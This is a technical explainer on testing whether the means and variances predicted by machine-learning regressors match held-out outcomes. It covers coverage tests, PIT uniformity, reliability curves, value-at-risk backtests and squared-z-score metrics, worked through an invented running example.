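# Checking the predicted uncertainty of machine-learning regressors against held-out outcomes

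## What a predicted mean and variance claim about an outcome

A regression model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the distance to the car ahead. Many regression models return a mean μ and a variance σ² for each case, which users usually read as a Gaussian (normal) distribution for the outcome, written N(μ, σ²). This is the model's predictive distribution, and σ, the square root of the variance, is its predicted standard deviation. Calibration is the agreement between this predicted uncertainty and the actual errors. It matters because other software uses σ. For example, *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Kalman filter, a common algorithm for tracking moving objects, needs the variance of each position estimate to combine new information with old. If that variance is too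 small, the filter gives a bad estimate too much weight.

Suppose a model predicts 20 ± 3, where 3 is one standard deviation, and the measured value is 27. N(20, 3²) puts about 2% of its probability at least 7 units away from 20, so this outcome is unusual but allowed. An outcome of 35 would be suspicious, but strictly, no single value can falsify the prediction, because a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere. Pion and Vazquez (2025) make this point for the models they study in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*. An outcome close to the predicted mean is just as inconclusive, since 21 fits 20 ± 3 but also fits 20 ± 1 and 20 ± 10.

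Many predictions can be checked together, even when their means and standard deviations differ, because they imply how often errors of a given size relative to σ should occur, and this can be compared with how often they do. If 400 predictions all had the right σ, about 8 outcomes would lie at least as far from their predicted means, measured in their own σ, as 27 lies from 20. In that case, 40 or more would do so by chance less than once in a trillion repetitions.

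### Where the stated standard deviation comes from

The simplest method, which Levi and colleagues use, treats the output of an ordinary neural network as μ and adds a second output for σ. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the Gaussian, which for one case is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. A smaller σ lowers the first term and raises the second, so the best σ² is the typical squared error. But training fits σ to the errors on the training data, which are unusually small for a flexible network. On new data the errors grow and σ does not, so the model is overconfident, meaning that it predicts too little uncertainty. Some models are underconfident instead, predicting too much.

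Other methods get σ from disagreement between models or from a probability model. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and the variance of their predictions serves as σ². A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model for unknown functions, gives the mean and variance at any input in closed form. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) also reviews methods that use the distance between a new case and the training data as the uncertainty. The checks below are meaningful for these methods only after that distance is converted into the units of the outcome.

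However it is computed, σ has to describe the gap between μ and the *measured* outcome, including measurement noise. Suppose an ensemble's members have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and this correctly describes the error of their mean relative to the true value. If the instrument adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 units, the errors on held-out data have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The ensemble spread alone will therefore test as overconfident by a factor of about three, because it omits the measurement noise. In the Bayesian formula that Dai and colleagues give, the noise enters through the likelihood, so the predictive distribution already contains it. Pion and Vazquez work with noise-free function values, so they need no noise term. The checks test only the total uncertainty; how it divides into noise and lack of knowledge matters later, when deciding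 how to respond to a failure.

### From a prediction and an outcome to something countable

For a measured outcome y, the error is y − μ and the z-score is z = (y − μ)/σ. For an outcome of 27 and a prediction of 20 ± 3, the error is 7 and the z-score is 2.33. If the predictive distributions are right, the z-scores of all cases follow N(0, 1), whatever their means and standard deviations, so the z-scores can be pooled.

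A prediction interval with a nominal level of 95% runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the predictive distribution. For a Gaussian, that is μ ± 1.96σ. With μ = 20 and σ = 3, the interval is 14.1 to 25.9, so an outcome of 27 falls outside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it is compared with the nominal level.

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome, u = F(y), where F is the prediction's cumulative distribution function. For a Gaussian, u = Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so an outcome of 27 has a PIT value of 0.99 and an outcome of 20 has 0.5. If F is continuous and correct, the probability that F(Y) is at most p equals the probability that Y is at most the p-quantile of F, which is p. Correct predictions therefore give PIT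 values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An outcome lies in the central 95% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.025 and 0.975, so coverage at that level measures only the fraction of PIT values in that range. Uniform PIT values guarantee the right coverage at every level.

Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) measures it by the average predicted variance, which does not depend on the outcomes. Shrinking every σ makes a model sharper, so sharpness is a merit only among models that are already calibrated.

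Most of these ideas are older than deep learning. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging a forecaster only by its forecasts and the outcomes that followed, and suggested using PIT values to do so. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, brought PIT histograms into econometrics. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed that poor forecasts can still produce a flat histogram, and proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a goal many have since adopted. Kuleshov and colleagues brought quantile calibration into deep learning, along with a recalibration method that adjusts a model's predicted uncertainty after training. Within a year, Levi and colleagues objected that this kind of calibration averages over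 the whole data set and so lets uninformative uncertainties pass. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) proposed a stricter definition, and "calibrated" has had several meanings in machine learning since then.

### Kinds of calibration

Four meanings of a predicted mean and variance matter most here. Y is the outcome, X is the input, and F is the predictive distribution, with mean μ and variance σ².

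1. **The true conditional distribution.** F(y) = P(Y ≤ y given X = x), for every input x and every y.
2. **Auto-calibration**, or calibration given the whole forecast. P(Y ≤ y given F) = F(y), for every y. Among all cases that receive N(20, 3²), the outcomes really do follow N(20, 3²).
3. **Variance calibration.** E[(Y − μ)² given σ] = σ². Among all cases with a stated standard deviation of 3, whatever their means, the squared error averages 9.
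4. **Uniform PIT values**, also called probabilistic or quantile calibration. P(F(Y) ≤ p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1, over all cases together.

A model that outputs the true conditional distribution is auto-calibrated, because pooling inputs with the same correct forecast leaves that forecast correct. Auto-calibration implies variance calibration. If outcomes that share a forecast have its mean μ and variance σ², their squared errors average σ², and this average stays the same when cases with different μ but the same σ are pooled. Auto-calibration also implies uniform PIT values. Gneiting and Resin (2022) state this theorem in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* and give counterexamples to the converse.

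Neither variance calibration nor uniformity of the PIT values implies the other. If a model's predictions are all 3 units too low and the outcomes scatter around their true means with standard deviation 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A stated σ of 5 is then variance calibrated, although 77% of the outcomes lie above the predicted mean. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) criticises variance calibration for letting a model "explain away its errors using its variance", and therefore conditions on the predicted mean as well as the variance. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022) note in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* that variance calibration does give uniform PIT values if the errors are unbiased and Gaussian. They also call variance calibration the most restrictive definition, which is hard to reconcile with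 the implications above because auto-calibration is stricter.

Levi and colleagues construct a forecaster whose PIT values are perfectly uniform even though its stated scale carries no information about which errors will be large. The outcome follows N(0, 1), and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero, with the absolute value of an independent standard normal number as its scale. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the outcome divided by the stated scale has exactly the distribution that the forecast implies. Levi and colleagues say that a Gaussian version also exists, though it can't be written down as simply.

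Variance calibration in the sense of Levi and colleagues concerns the squared error about the predicted mean, and a perfect forecaster passes. It is easily confused with a notion from Gneiting and Resin, who define calibration for any property of a forecast. Applied to the variance, their definition concerns the spread of the outcomes among cases with the same stated variance. A perfect forecaster fails it when those cases have different true means, because the outcomes then spread more widely than any one forecast.

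A finite set of outcomes cannot reliably show that a deterministic forecaster, which always returns the same distribution for the same input, predicts the true conditional distribution when inputs never repeat exactly. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove this in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. They consider any procedure that looks at the data and sometimes answers "yes, this forecaster is right at nearly every input". They show that some other data distribution exists under which the same forecaster is badly wrong at almost every input and the procedure answers yes at least as often. For example, each input might fix its outcome without any noise, but the outcomes might vary so erratically from one input to the next that no finite sample differs visibly from noise. This is the single-outcome problem again, since each input supplies only one outcome.

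Auto-calibration is only slightly easier to test. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, judge it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression. It requires grouping cases by both μ and σ, and dividing 400 cases into ten groups by μ and each of those into ten by σ leaves four outcomes per cell. Variance calibration requires grouping by σ alone, which is feasible but loses some detail. Uniformity of the PIT values requires no grouping, which makes it the easiest of the four to test and also among the weakest.

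Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a forecaster devised by the meteorologist Hamill. The true distribution is N(m, 1), with m changing from case to case. The forecaster picks at random among N(m + ½, 1), N(m − ½, 1) and N(m, 1.69), so every forecast is wrong. The cumulative distribution of the PIT values still stays within 0.0032 of uniform, which is less than the standard error of 0.005 for a frequency near one half with 10,000 outcomes. Grouping the forecasts by stated variance reveals the error, because the mean squared error is 1.25 when the stated variance is 1, and 1 when the stated variance is 1.69.

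### Calibrated and useless

Even an auto-calibrated model can be uninformative. In the same simulation, m follows N(0, 1), so the outcomes overall follow N(0, 2). Gneiting and colleagues include a "climatological" forecaster that ignores m and issues N(0, 2) for every case. Over 10,000 cases, its PIT histogram is as flat as that of the ideal forecaster, which issues N(m, 1). The constant forecast is also variance calibrated and auto-calibrated, because conditioning on a forecast that never changes leaves the outcome distribution at N(0, 2). It fails only one of the four conditions, the one that nobody can verify. Its 95% intervals are the same for every case and 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

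Whatever the data, a model can return the population mean and standard deviation for every input. If the population is Gaussian, these predictions will pass every check that does not use the inputs. If it is not, the PIT values will have the wrong shape, but the variance will still be right. Diebold and colleagues tried a version of this with simulated asset returns, in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. They estimated one overall distribution from 4,000 returns and issued it unchanged for the next 4,000. The PIT histogram was almost perfect, although the forecast gave no information about the day-to-day risk that a bank would want to know. They detected the failure only when they examined the PIT values in order and found that the squared deviations from their average were correlated over time.

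A calibration result should be reported with a sharpness figure, and preferably also a measure of how much σ varies between cases. Levi and colleagues suggest the coefficient of variation of σ (its standard deviation divided by its mean), which is zero when a model predicts the same uncertainty for every case.

### What makes a held-out set fair

A held-out outcome here is a measured value that nobody used to train, tune or rescale the model. Training outcomes are useless for checking predicted uncertainty, and Gaussian processes are the extreme case. When a Gaussian process interpolates exact observations, its predictive distribution at each training point shrinks to the observed value. Pion and Vazquez note that coverage computed at those points is 100% at every nominal level, however bad the model is elsewhere.

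Data used to rescale a model's predicted uncertainty are no longer held out, which is easy to forget. The recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues fits a monotone curve to the PIT values of a separate data set, and such a curve can always make those values uniform. Any model would pass a check on the same data, so Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a third set for diagnosis. Choosing among ten models by their calibration on the test set also makes that set a less reliable check, but the effect is milder.

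Cross-validation, which trains the model repeatedly and leaves out a different part of the data each time, is a partial substitute. It keeps each outcome out of its own forecast, but two outcomes can still contribute to each other's forecasts. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract on Dawid's approach, identifies this as an indirect source of over-optimism that strictly sequential forecasting avoids.

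The outcomes should also be independent of one another, meaning that one error doesn't help predict the next. Suppose that 400 outcomes come from 40 objects, each measured ten times with nearly the same error. Averages over these outcomes fluctuate about as much as averages over 40 independent outcomes, which is roughly three times as much as averages over 400 would. A correct model will therefore often fail tests that assume 400 independent outcomes. For sequential forecasts, Diebold and colleagues proved that if each forecast is the correct distribution given all earlier outcomes, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. Dependence among these PIT values is therefore a fault of the forecasts rather than an effect of the sampling.

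Calibration also does not automatically carry over from one population to another. Zhao and colleagues stress that a model can have uniform PIT values over everyone and still be wrong in opposite directions for men and for women. The held-out cases have to come from the population the model is meant for.

### The running example

All the calculations below use one invented example. A model predicts a distribution N(μᵢ, σᵢ²) for each of 400 independent held-out outcomes. The true errors are Gaussian with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1.2σᵢ, so a prediction of 20 ± 3 should be 20 ± 3.6.

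The z-scores therefore follow N(0, 1.44) instead of N(0, 1). About 21 of the 400 outcomes should fall more than 2.33 stated standard deviations from the predicted mean, compared with about 8 if the stated σᵢ were correct. The model fails all four kinds of calibration, but multiplying each σᵢ by 1.2 would correct all four, because the understatement is the same for every input and every σ. Real models can seldom be corrected this simply, because their errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, or their σ is too small for some cases and too large for others. The example deliberately omits these complications, so the remaining question is whether 400 outcomes are enough to reveal an understatement of this size, and which test would reveal it.

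## Counting how many outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals

The simplest way to test σ is to measure coverage, which many papers call the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, turns coverage into a test that ends in a plain accept or reject:

1. Choose a nominal level, say 95%, before looking at the outcomes.
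2. For each case, compute μ ± kσ, where k is the number of standard deviations that gives a Gaussian the chosen level (1.96 for 95%).
3. Count the outcomes that fall inside their intervals (the hits).
4. Compare the count with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when n independent outcomes all have the same chance of being hits. Reject the model if a calibrated one would produce a count at least that low, or at least that high, less than 2.5% of the time.

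With 400 outcomes, the expected count inside the 95% intervals is 380, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 4.4, and the test accepts any count from 371 to 388. In the running example, the true standard deviation of the errors is 1.2 times the stated σ, so an interval of ±1.96σ reaches only 1.96/1.2 = 1.63 true standard deviations. It covers 89.8% of outcomes, or about 359 of the 400. A calibrated model would have a count of 359 or lower in about one of every 70,000 test sets.

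### How precisely a count measures coverage

Observed coverage needs an error bar. The textbook formula, observed coverage plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is unreliable near 100%. If all 400 outcomes fall inside their predicted intervals, for example, the error bar has zero width. Wilson's interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each possible value of the true coverage instead of from the observed coverage. It includes every value that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed coverage. An exact interval, which includes every value that a binomial test would not reject, is usually a little wider.

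If 359 of 400 outcomes fall inside their predicted intervals, Wilson's 95% interval for the coverage runs from 86.4% to 92.4%. If the errors are Gaussian and unbiased, they are then between 1.11 and 1.31 times as large as stated. So 400 outcomes are plenty to show that the model is overconfident, but they leave the size of the correction fairly uncertain.

The table below gives Wilson's interval for a test in which exactly 95% of the outcomes fall inside their predicted intervals. The last column shows how large an understatement of the uncertainty the two-sided test at the 95% level detects 80% of the time, again assuming unbiased Gaussian errors.

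| Held-out outcomes | Wilson interval at 95% observed coverage | Errors must exceed the stated size by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83.5% to 98.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 88.8% to 97.8% | 31% |
| 400 | 92.4% to 96.7% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.2% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% to 95.4% | 3% |

Passing the test with 40 outcomes is almost no evidence that a model's σ is right. With 10,000 outcomes, the test starts to reject models whose σ is wrong by an amount few users would care about. Setting explicit tolerances can solve this problem.

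Some intervals come with a coverage guarantee that can hold even when the count fails the check. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on a separate calibration set, has such a guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the usual guarantee concerns average coverage over many possible calibration sets. With only 100 calibration outcomes, the true coverage of a particular 90% predictor varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Many of these predictors will rightly fail a check on a large test set, because the user relies on one predictor and not on the average.

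### Which levels people use, and which work best

One common practice is to count the outcomes within 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations of the predicted mean, where a Gaussian has 68.3%, 95.4% and 99.7% of its probability. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, single out the first two levels for models that estimate blood pressure and similar quantities from optical pulse sensors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, report all three.

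Other papers check coverage at a single high level. *PRecover 1.0* (2026) evaluates its prediction intervals at 90%, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) suggests using 2 standard deviations for methods that output no known distribution. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, explains that the convention in thermochemistry is to report the half-width of a 95% interval. A reader who has only that half-width can't convert it to a standard deviation without assuming a distribution, so coverage is the natural test. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 as typical targets and warn against going much higher, because a prediction of 0.7 ± 100 covers everything and is useless.

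Grids of levels are also common. Valentin uses ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and the software library *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) uses 99. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report coverage at 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, plus one summary number from a wider grid. In *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, Pernot (2022) chooses 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, arguing that low levels have little practical interest.

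Some nominal levels are better than others for detecting a wrong σ. The third column below gives the shortfall in coverage for the running example, divided by its binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/400), where p is the nominal level. The fourth column gives the chance that the two-sided 5% test rejects this model. The last column gives the chance that the same test rejects an underconfident model, whose σ is too large by a factor of 1.2.

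| Nominal level | Expected coverage | Shortfall in standard errors | Overconfidence detected | Underconfidence detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.6% | 3.0 | 82% | 89% |
| 68.3% (1σ) | 59.5% | 3.8 | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 4.7 | 98% | 98% |
| 95% | 89.8% | 4.8 | 97% | 92% |
| 99% | 96.8% | 4.4 | 89% | 45% |
| 99.7% (3σ) | 98.8% | 3.7 | 73% | 0% |

The 50% level detects errors in σ poorly because changing σ moves few outcomes into or out of such a narrow interval, and the count inside the interval fluctuates most at 50%. At 3σ, misses are too rare. A calibrated model averages about one miss in 400 outcomes and has none a third of the time, so finding no misses is no evidence that σ is too large. The 90% level is best at detecting both a σ that is too small and one that is too large. When σ is too small, the shortfall in standard errors is larger at the 95% level, but that level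 detects the problem slightly less often, partly because the number of misses varies more when misses are more frequent than the model implies. For a σ that is wrong by only a few percent, the most sensitive single level is about 86%.

These figures are for one test at a time and for Gaussian errors. With real models, checking a second level often reveals problems that the first does not. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, warn that coverage can be right at one level and wrong at others. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) gives an extreme example in its comparison of forecasting methods at targets of 85%, 90% and 95%. One method, CF-RNN, covers 92.8% of outcomes at all three targets, with intervals of the same average length each time. This coverage would look reasonable if tested only at 90% or 95%, but the results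 at all three targets show that the intervals don't change with the requested level.

On data from a semiconductor factory, Choi and colleagues multiply each method's uncertainties by one constant, chosen on validation data to bring the coverage at 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations as close as possible to the Gaussian values. On the test data, all four methods then cover between 67.9% and 68.2% of outcomes at 1σ, very close to the Gaussian 68.3%. At 3σ they cover only 91.6% to 95.7%, so between 43 and 84 outcomes in a thousand fall outside an interval that should miss about three. No single constant can correct the coverage at both 1σ and 3σ.

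### When the errors are not Gaussian

Such a mismatch has at least two possible causes. σ may be too large for some cases and too small for others, or σ may be right while the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Because the factor k comes from the Gaussian distribution, the second possibility makes it unclear whether coverage is still meaningful when only the variance is right.

The interval ±1.96σ, which contains 95% of normally distributed errors, can also contain about 95% of errors with heavier tails. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, studies errors that follow Student's t distribution, a bell shape whose tails grow heavier as a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. Pernot scales the distribution so that its standard deviation equals the stated σ, and finds that ±1.96σ covers between 94.5% and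 95.5% of errors for every ν above 3. Coverage is 95.0% for ν = 4, even though the tails are very heavy.

Rare, very large errors contribute a lot to the variance, so if the variance is fixed, the ordinary errors have to be smaller than a Gaussian's. Compared with a Gaussian, more outcomes therefore lie near the prediction, more lie very far from it, and fewer lie in between. These differences happen to cancel at roughly two standard deviations, so an interval extending that far on either side of the prediction contains about as many outcomes as it would under a Gaussian.

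If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 4 and the predicted standard deviation σ is exactly right, 77.0% of outcomes fall within 1σ and 98.7% within 3σ, compared with 68.3% and 99.7% for a Gaussian. With 400 outcomes, the difference at 1σ is 3.7 standard errors, so someone comparing the 1σ count with the Gaussian value would usually judge the model underconfident. From the 3σ count, they would usually judge the same model overconfident. They would be right to reject the Gaussian shape in both cases, but wrong to conclude that σ is too large or too small.

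Pernot then applied the 95% test to 33 data sets of materials properties, with predictions from random forests (averages over many decision trees) whose uncertainties other researchers had recalibrated. The z-scores closely followed a scaled Student's t distribution in all but two sets. Pernot set aside ten sets as untestable because their squared z-scores were too skewed. Of the remaining 23, 18 passed, and the other five failed with slightly too much coverage, at most 97%. At 1σ, all 33 sets had more coverage than their target, as expected from the trade-off.

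This is good evidence that the 95% count is a robust check of σ for errors of this kind, and it suggests using 95% rather than 90% when the shape of the error distribution is uncertain, despite the slightly lower sensitivity. The evidence is narrower than the number of data sets suggests, because all 33 come from one field and one type of model. The uncertainties had also been recalibrated, so the high pass rate is little evidence of how good random forests' uncertainties are without recalibration. The method also excludes the sets with the heaviest tails, where a user would most want help. Pernot compared the results with those of a test based on the mean squared z-score, which heavy tails affect more. That test could be used on only 17 of the sets, and the two methods agreed on 13 of them.

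The 95% check is robust to the shape of the error distribution, so it can miss heavy tails. A model whose errors follow a Student's t distribution with ν = 4 passes at 95%, but its errors fall outside the 3σ intervals about five times as often as Gaussian errors would. Anyone who relies on σ to rule out extreme errors needs to check the extremes separately, with enough data to observe rare misses.

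### Plotting coverage at many levels

A user can also compute coverage at many levels and plot it against the nominal level. A calibrated model gives points close to the diagonal. In the running example, the curve is below the diagonal at every level, and the gap is widest near the 73% level, at 8.8 percentage points. The evidence of miscalibration is strongest at 90% and 95%, where the gap is smaller but larger relative to chance variation. Judging such a reliability curve by eye is risky with few data. Valentin plots curves for a perfectly calibrated model tested on ten outcomes, and they stray far from the diagonal on both sides.

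Kuleshov and colleagues introduced the calibration curve to deep learning, along with a score, the weighted sum of squared gaps Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)². Here pⱼ is a nominal level, p̂ⱼ the observed share and wⱼ a weight, which they set to 1 in their experiments. Others average the absolute gaps, or measure the area between the curve and the diagonal, known as the miscalibration area. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) gives formulas for both the area and the squared score. Papers are inconsistent in their use of "calibration error", "expected calibration error" and "coverage calibration error", each of which can mean an absolute or a squared gap.

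Papers also differ in which outcomes they count, a difference that is less visible but matters more. Kuleshov and colleagues count outcomes below a quantile, so at the 90% level they check whether 90% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90% quantile. Valentin and many others count outcomes inside a central interval. In the running example, the errors are unbiased, so the quantile curve crosses the diagonal at 50%. It lies above the diagonal to the left of 50% and below it to the right. With many evenly spaced levels, the miscalibration area is 0.058 for central intervals and exactly half that, 0.029, for quantiles. Kuleshov and colleagues' score, with ten levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and equal weights, is 0.041 for central intervals and 0.010 for quantiles. Scores from papers that use different conventions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and data.

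Even a perfectly calibrated model has gaps between expected and observed proportions by chance, so zero is the wrong benchmark. Its miscalibration area averages about 0.016 with 400 outcomes and 0.031 with 100. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, works through an example with eleven levels and a mean absolute gap of 0.043. That gap could be a real fault or just noise, since a perfectly calibrated model tested on 50 outcomes would average about 0.04. In the original experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues' smallest data set had 194 examples, and they held out a quarter for testing. With eleven equally weighted levels from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.034 on a test set of that size, which is higher than many of the scores they report after recalibration.

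Summary scores also merge different faults. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) argues that the miscalibration area combines the effects of a wrong spread and a non-Gaussian error distribution, so a model with a correct σ and heavy-tailed errors gets a bad score. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) points out that a model can also get a perfect score of zero while being overconfident on half the cases and underconfident on the other half.

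With Gaussian errors, the cancellation is less complete. Suppose the errors are 1.5 times the stated size for half the cases and 1/1.5 times for the rest. Coverage at 1σ is then 68.1%, almost exactly right, and the areas above and below the diagonal are equal. But coverage at the 95% level is only 90.3%, a shortfall that 400 outcomes would usually be enough to detect. Checking coverage at high levels is therefore more likely to detect this fault than measuring the area, but neither check can identify which cases have the wrong uncertainty. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) repeats the coverage test within groups of cases to find them.

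### Correcting for many tests

Testing ten levels also gives a calibrated model ten chances to fail. If the tests were independent, at least one would reject the model about 40% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The tests are positively correlated because the same outcomes enter every count. Valentin notes that this lowers the rate somewhat but leaves it far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten levels, each test uses 0.5% instead of 5%, and the model passes only if it passes all ten. The chance of a false alarm in any of the tests is then at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. In the running example, rejection at the 95% level now takes 34 misses instead of 30, and the chance of detecting the fault at that level falls from 97% to 89%. Testing the other nine levels recovers some of that loss, but not all of it.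 The correction allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, but tests at neighbouring levels nearly duplicate each other. For example, the 85% and 95% tests classify an outcome differently only if it lies in the narrow strip between the two intervals. A single test of the whole curve takes this overlap into account.

An analyst who only wants to know whether σ has the right size will get a clearer answer from testing one level fixed in advance, or two with the significance threshold halved, than from testing ten. The correction for multiple tests still matters when an analyst looks at the whole curve first and then tests only the level with the worst gap, because that amounts to testing every level.

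### Misses above and below

A 95% interval should miss 2.5% of outcomes on each side, but total coverage can be right even when the misses fall mostly on one side. The previous section's model predicts 3 units too low, and its stated σ is 5 when the true scatter is 4. If its errors are Gaussian, its 95% intervals cover 95.5% of outcomes, very close to the target. But in a test with 400 outcomes, about 18 lie above their intervals and usually none below, while a calibrated model would average ten on each side.

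The number of misses on each side can be checked with its own binomial test, using a miss probability of 2.5%. A quicker check is whether the misses split between the two sides like tosses of a fair coin. If both sides were equally likely, eighteen misses would all fall on the same side about once in 131,000 times. The running example has around 20 misses on each side, twice the expected number, which indicates that σ is too small but the predictions are not biased.

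The direction of a miss often matters to the user as well. Underestimating electricity demand risks a blackout, while overestimating it wastes money. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) addresses this by giving each side of the interval its own guarantee.

### Tests from finance, and misses that cluster

Banks have counted misses for decades. A bank states its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%, and supervisors count the days on which it does. Paul Kupiec proposed the standard test in 1995. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out, the test compares the likelihood of the data at the promised miss rate p with the likelihood at the observed rate π. With T₁ misses and T₀ hits,

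LR = −2 log [ (1 − p)^T₀ p^T₁ / ((1 − π)^T₀ π^T₁) ].

For a model with the right miss rate, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 41 misses in 400 outcomes and a predicted miss rate of 5%, LR is 18.0, and a value that large would occur by chance in about 2 of 100,000 tests. The exact binomial test gives nearly the same answer and needs no approximation, so it is the better choice when few misses are expected, such as the two or three expected in a year of trading at the 1% level.

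Neither test accounts for the order of the misses, which can matter more than their number when forecasts are made over time. A bank that has all its misses in the same fortnight is in much greater danger than one whose misses are spread over the year. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen introduced a second likelihood ratio to test whether the probability of a miss depends on whether the previous outcome was a miss. It compares a model with two miss rates, one after misses and one after hits, against a model with a single rate. The resulting statistic again has one degree of freedom. Adding it to Kupiec's gives a joint test of the number and order of the misses, with two degrees of freedom.

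If 20 of 400 daily outcomes fall outside their predicted intervals, the miss rate is exactly the nominal 5% and Kupiec's likelihood ratio statistic is zero. With independent misses, about one should come the day after another. If five do, the miss rate is 25% after a miss and 4% after an outcome inside the interval. Christoffersen's statistic is then 9.9, which independent misses would exceed in fewer than two of every thousand tests. The joint test of coverage and independence also rejects the model, with a p-value of 0.007.

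Christoffersen's test relates each hit or miss only to the one before it, so it is less suited to detecting misses that become more common for a whole season. Coverage over a moving window shows such changes more directly. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes it for three large pretrained forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5, on daily bicycle rentals. Over windows of 100 consecutive forecasts, the coverage of their 80% intervals rises and falls with the seasons and sometimes drops below 60%. For 100 independent outcomes and a true coverage of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so 60% is five standard errors too low.

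## Testing whether errors are as large as stated

Counting misses ignores how far each outcome lies from its prediction. At the 95% level, an error of two stated standard deviations and an error of ten each count as one miss. Tests based on squared errors use the distances as well. They start from a simple model of what a correct σ means:

E = σε,

where E is the error y − μ and ε is a random variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The model leaves the shape of ε open.

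Dividing the error by σ gives the z-score, which under this model is just ε, so squared z-scores should average 1. Their mean over the test set is the ZMS, and the first test compares it with 1. The second test doesn't divide. If E² averages σ² in each case, the mean squared error over the whole test set should equal the mean stated variance. The relative calibration error compares the square roots of the two:

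RCE = (RMV − RMSE) / RMV,

where RMV is the root of the mean stated variance and RMSE the root mean squared error. Its target is 0. The signs run in opposite directions: an overconfident model has a ZMS above 1 and an RCE below 0. In the running example, ZMS is 1.44 and RCE is −0.2.

Since E² = σ²z², the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean variance is Σσᵢ²zᵢ² / Σσᵢ². This ratio averages the squared z-scores with weights proportional to σ², whereas ZMS weights every case equally. If σ is constant, the two tests are equivalent and RCE = 1 − √ZMS. If σ varies, RCE can miss misstated uncertainties that ZMS detects. Suppose a model predicts σ = 1 for half the cases and σ = 3 for the rest, but the errors have a standard deviation of 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. RCE is still 0, because the swap changes neither average, but ZMS is (9 + 1/9)/2, or about 4.6. Pernot warned in 2022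 that comparing the two averages ignores which error belongs to which uncertainty, so the averages can agree by luck.

ZMS has many names. Birge introduced it in 1932 to check the residuals of least-squares fits, and metrologists still call it the Birge ratio. For residuals of a fit, the divisor is the number of outcomes minus the number of fitted parameters, a correction that held-out outcomes don't need. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) writes ZMS as χ². The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls it the mean squared normalized residual and computes it for a line fitted to galaxy data. The result is 13.8 with the reported uncertainties, which means the scatter is about 3.7 times as large as they imply, and 1.03 with inflated uncertainties.

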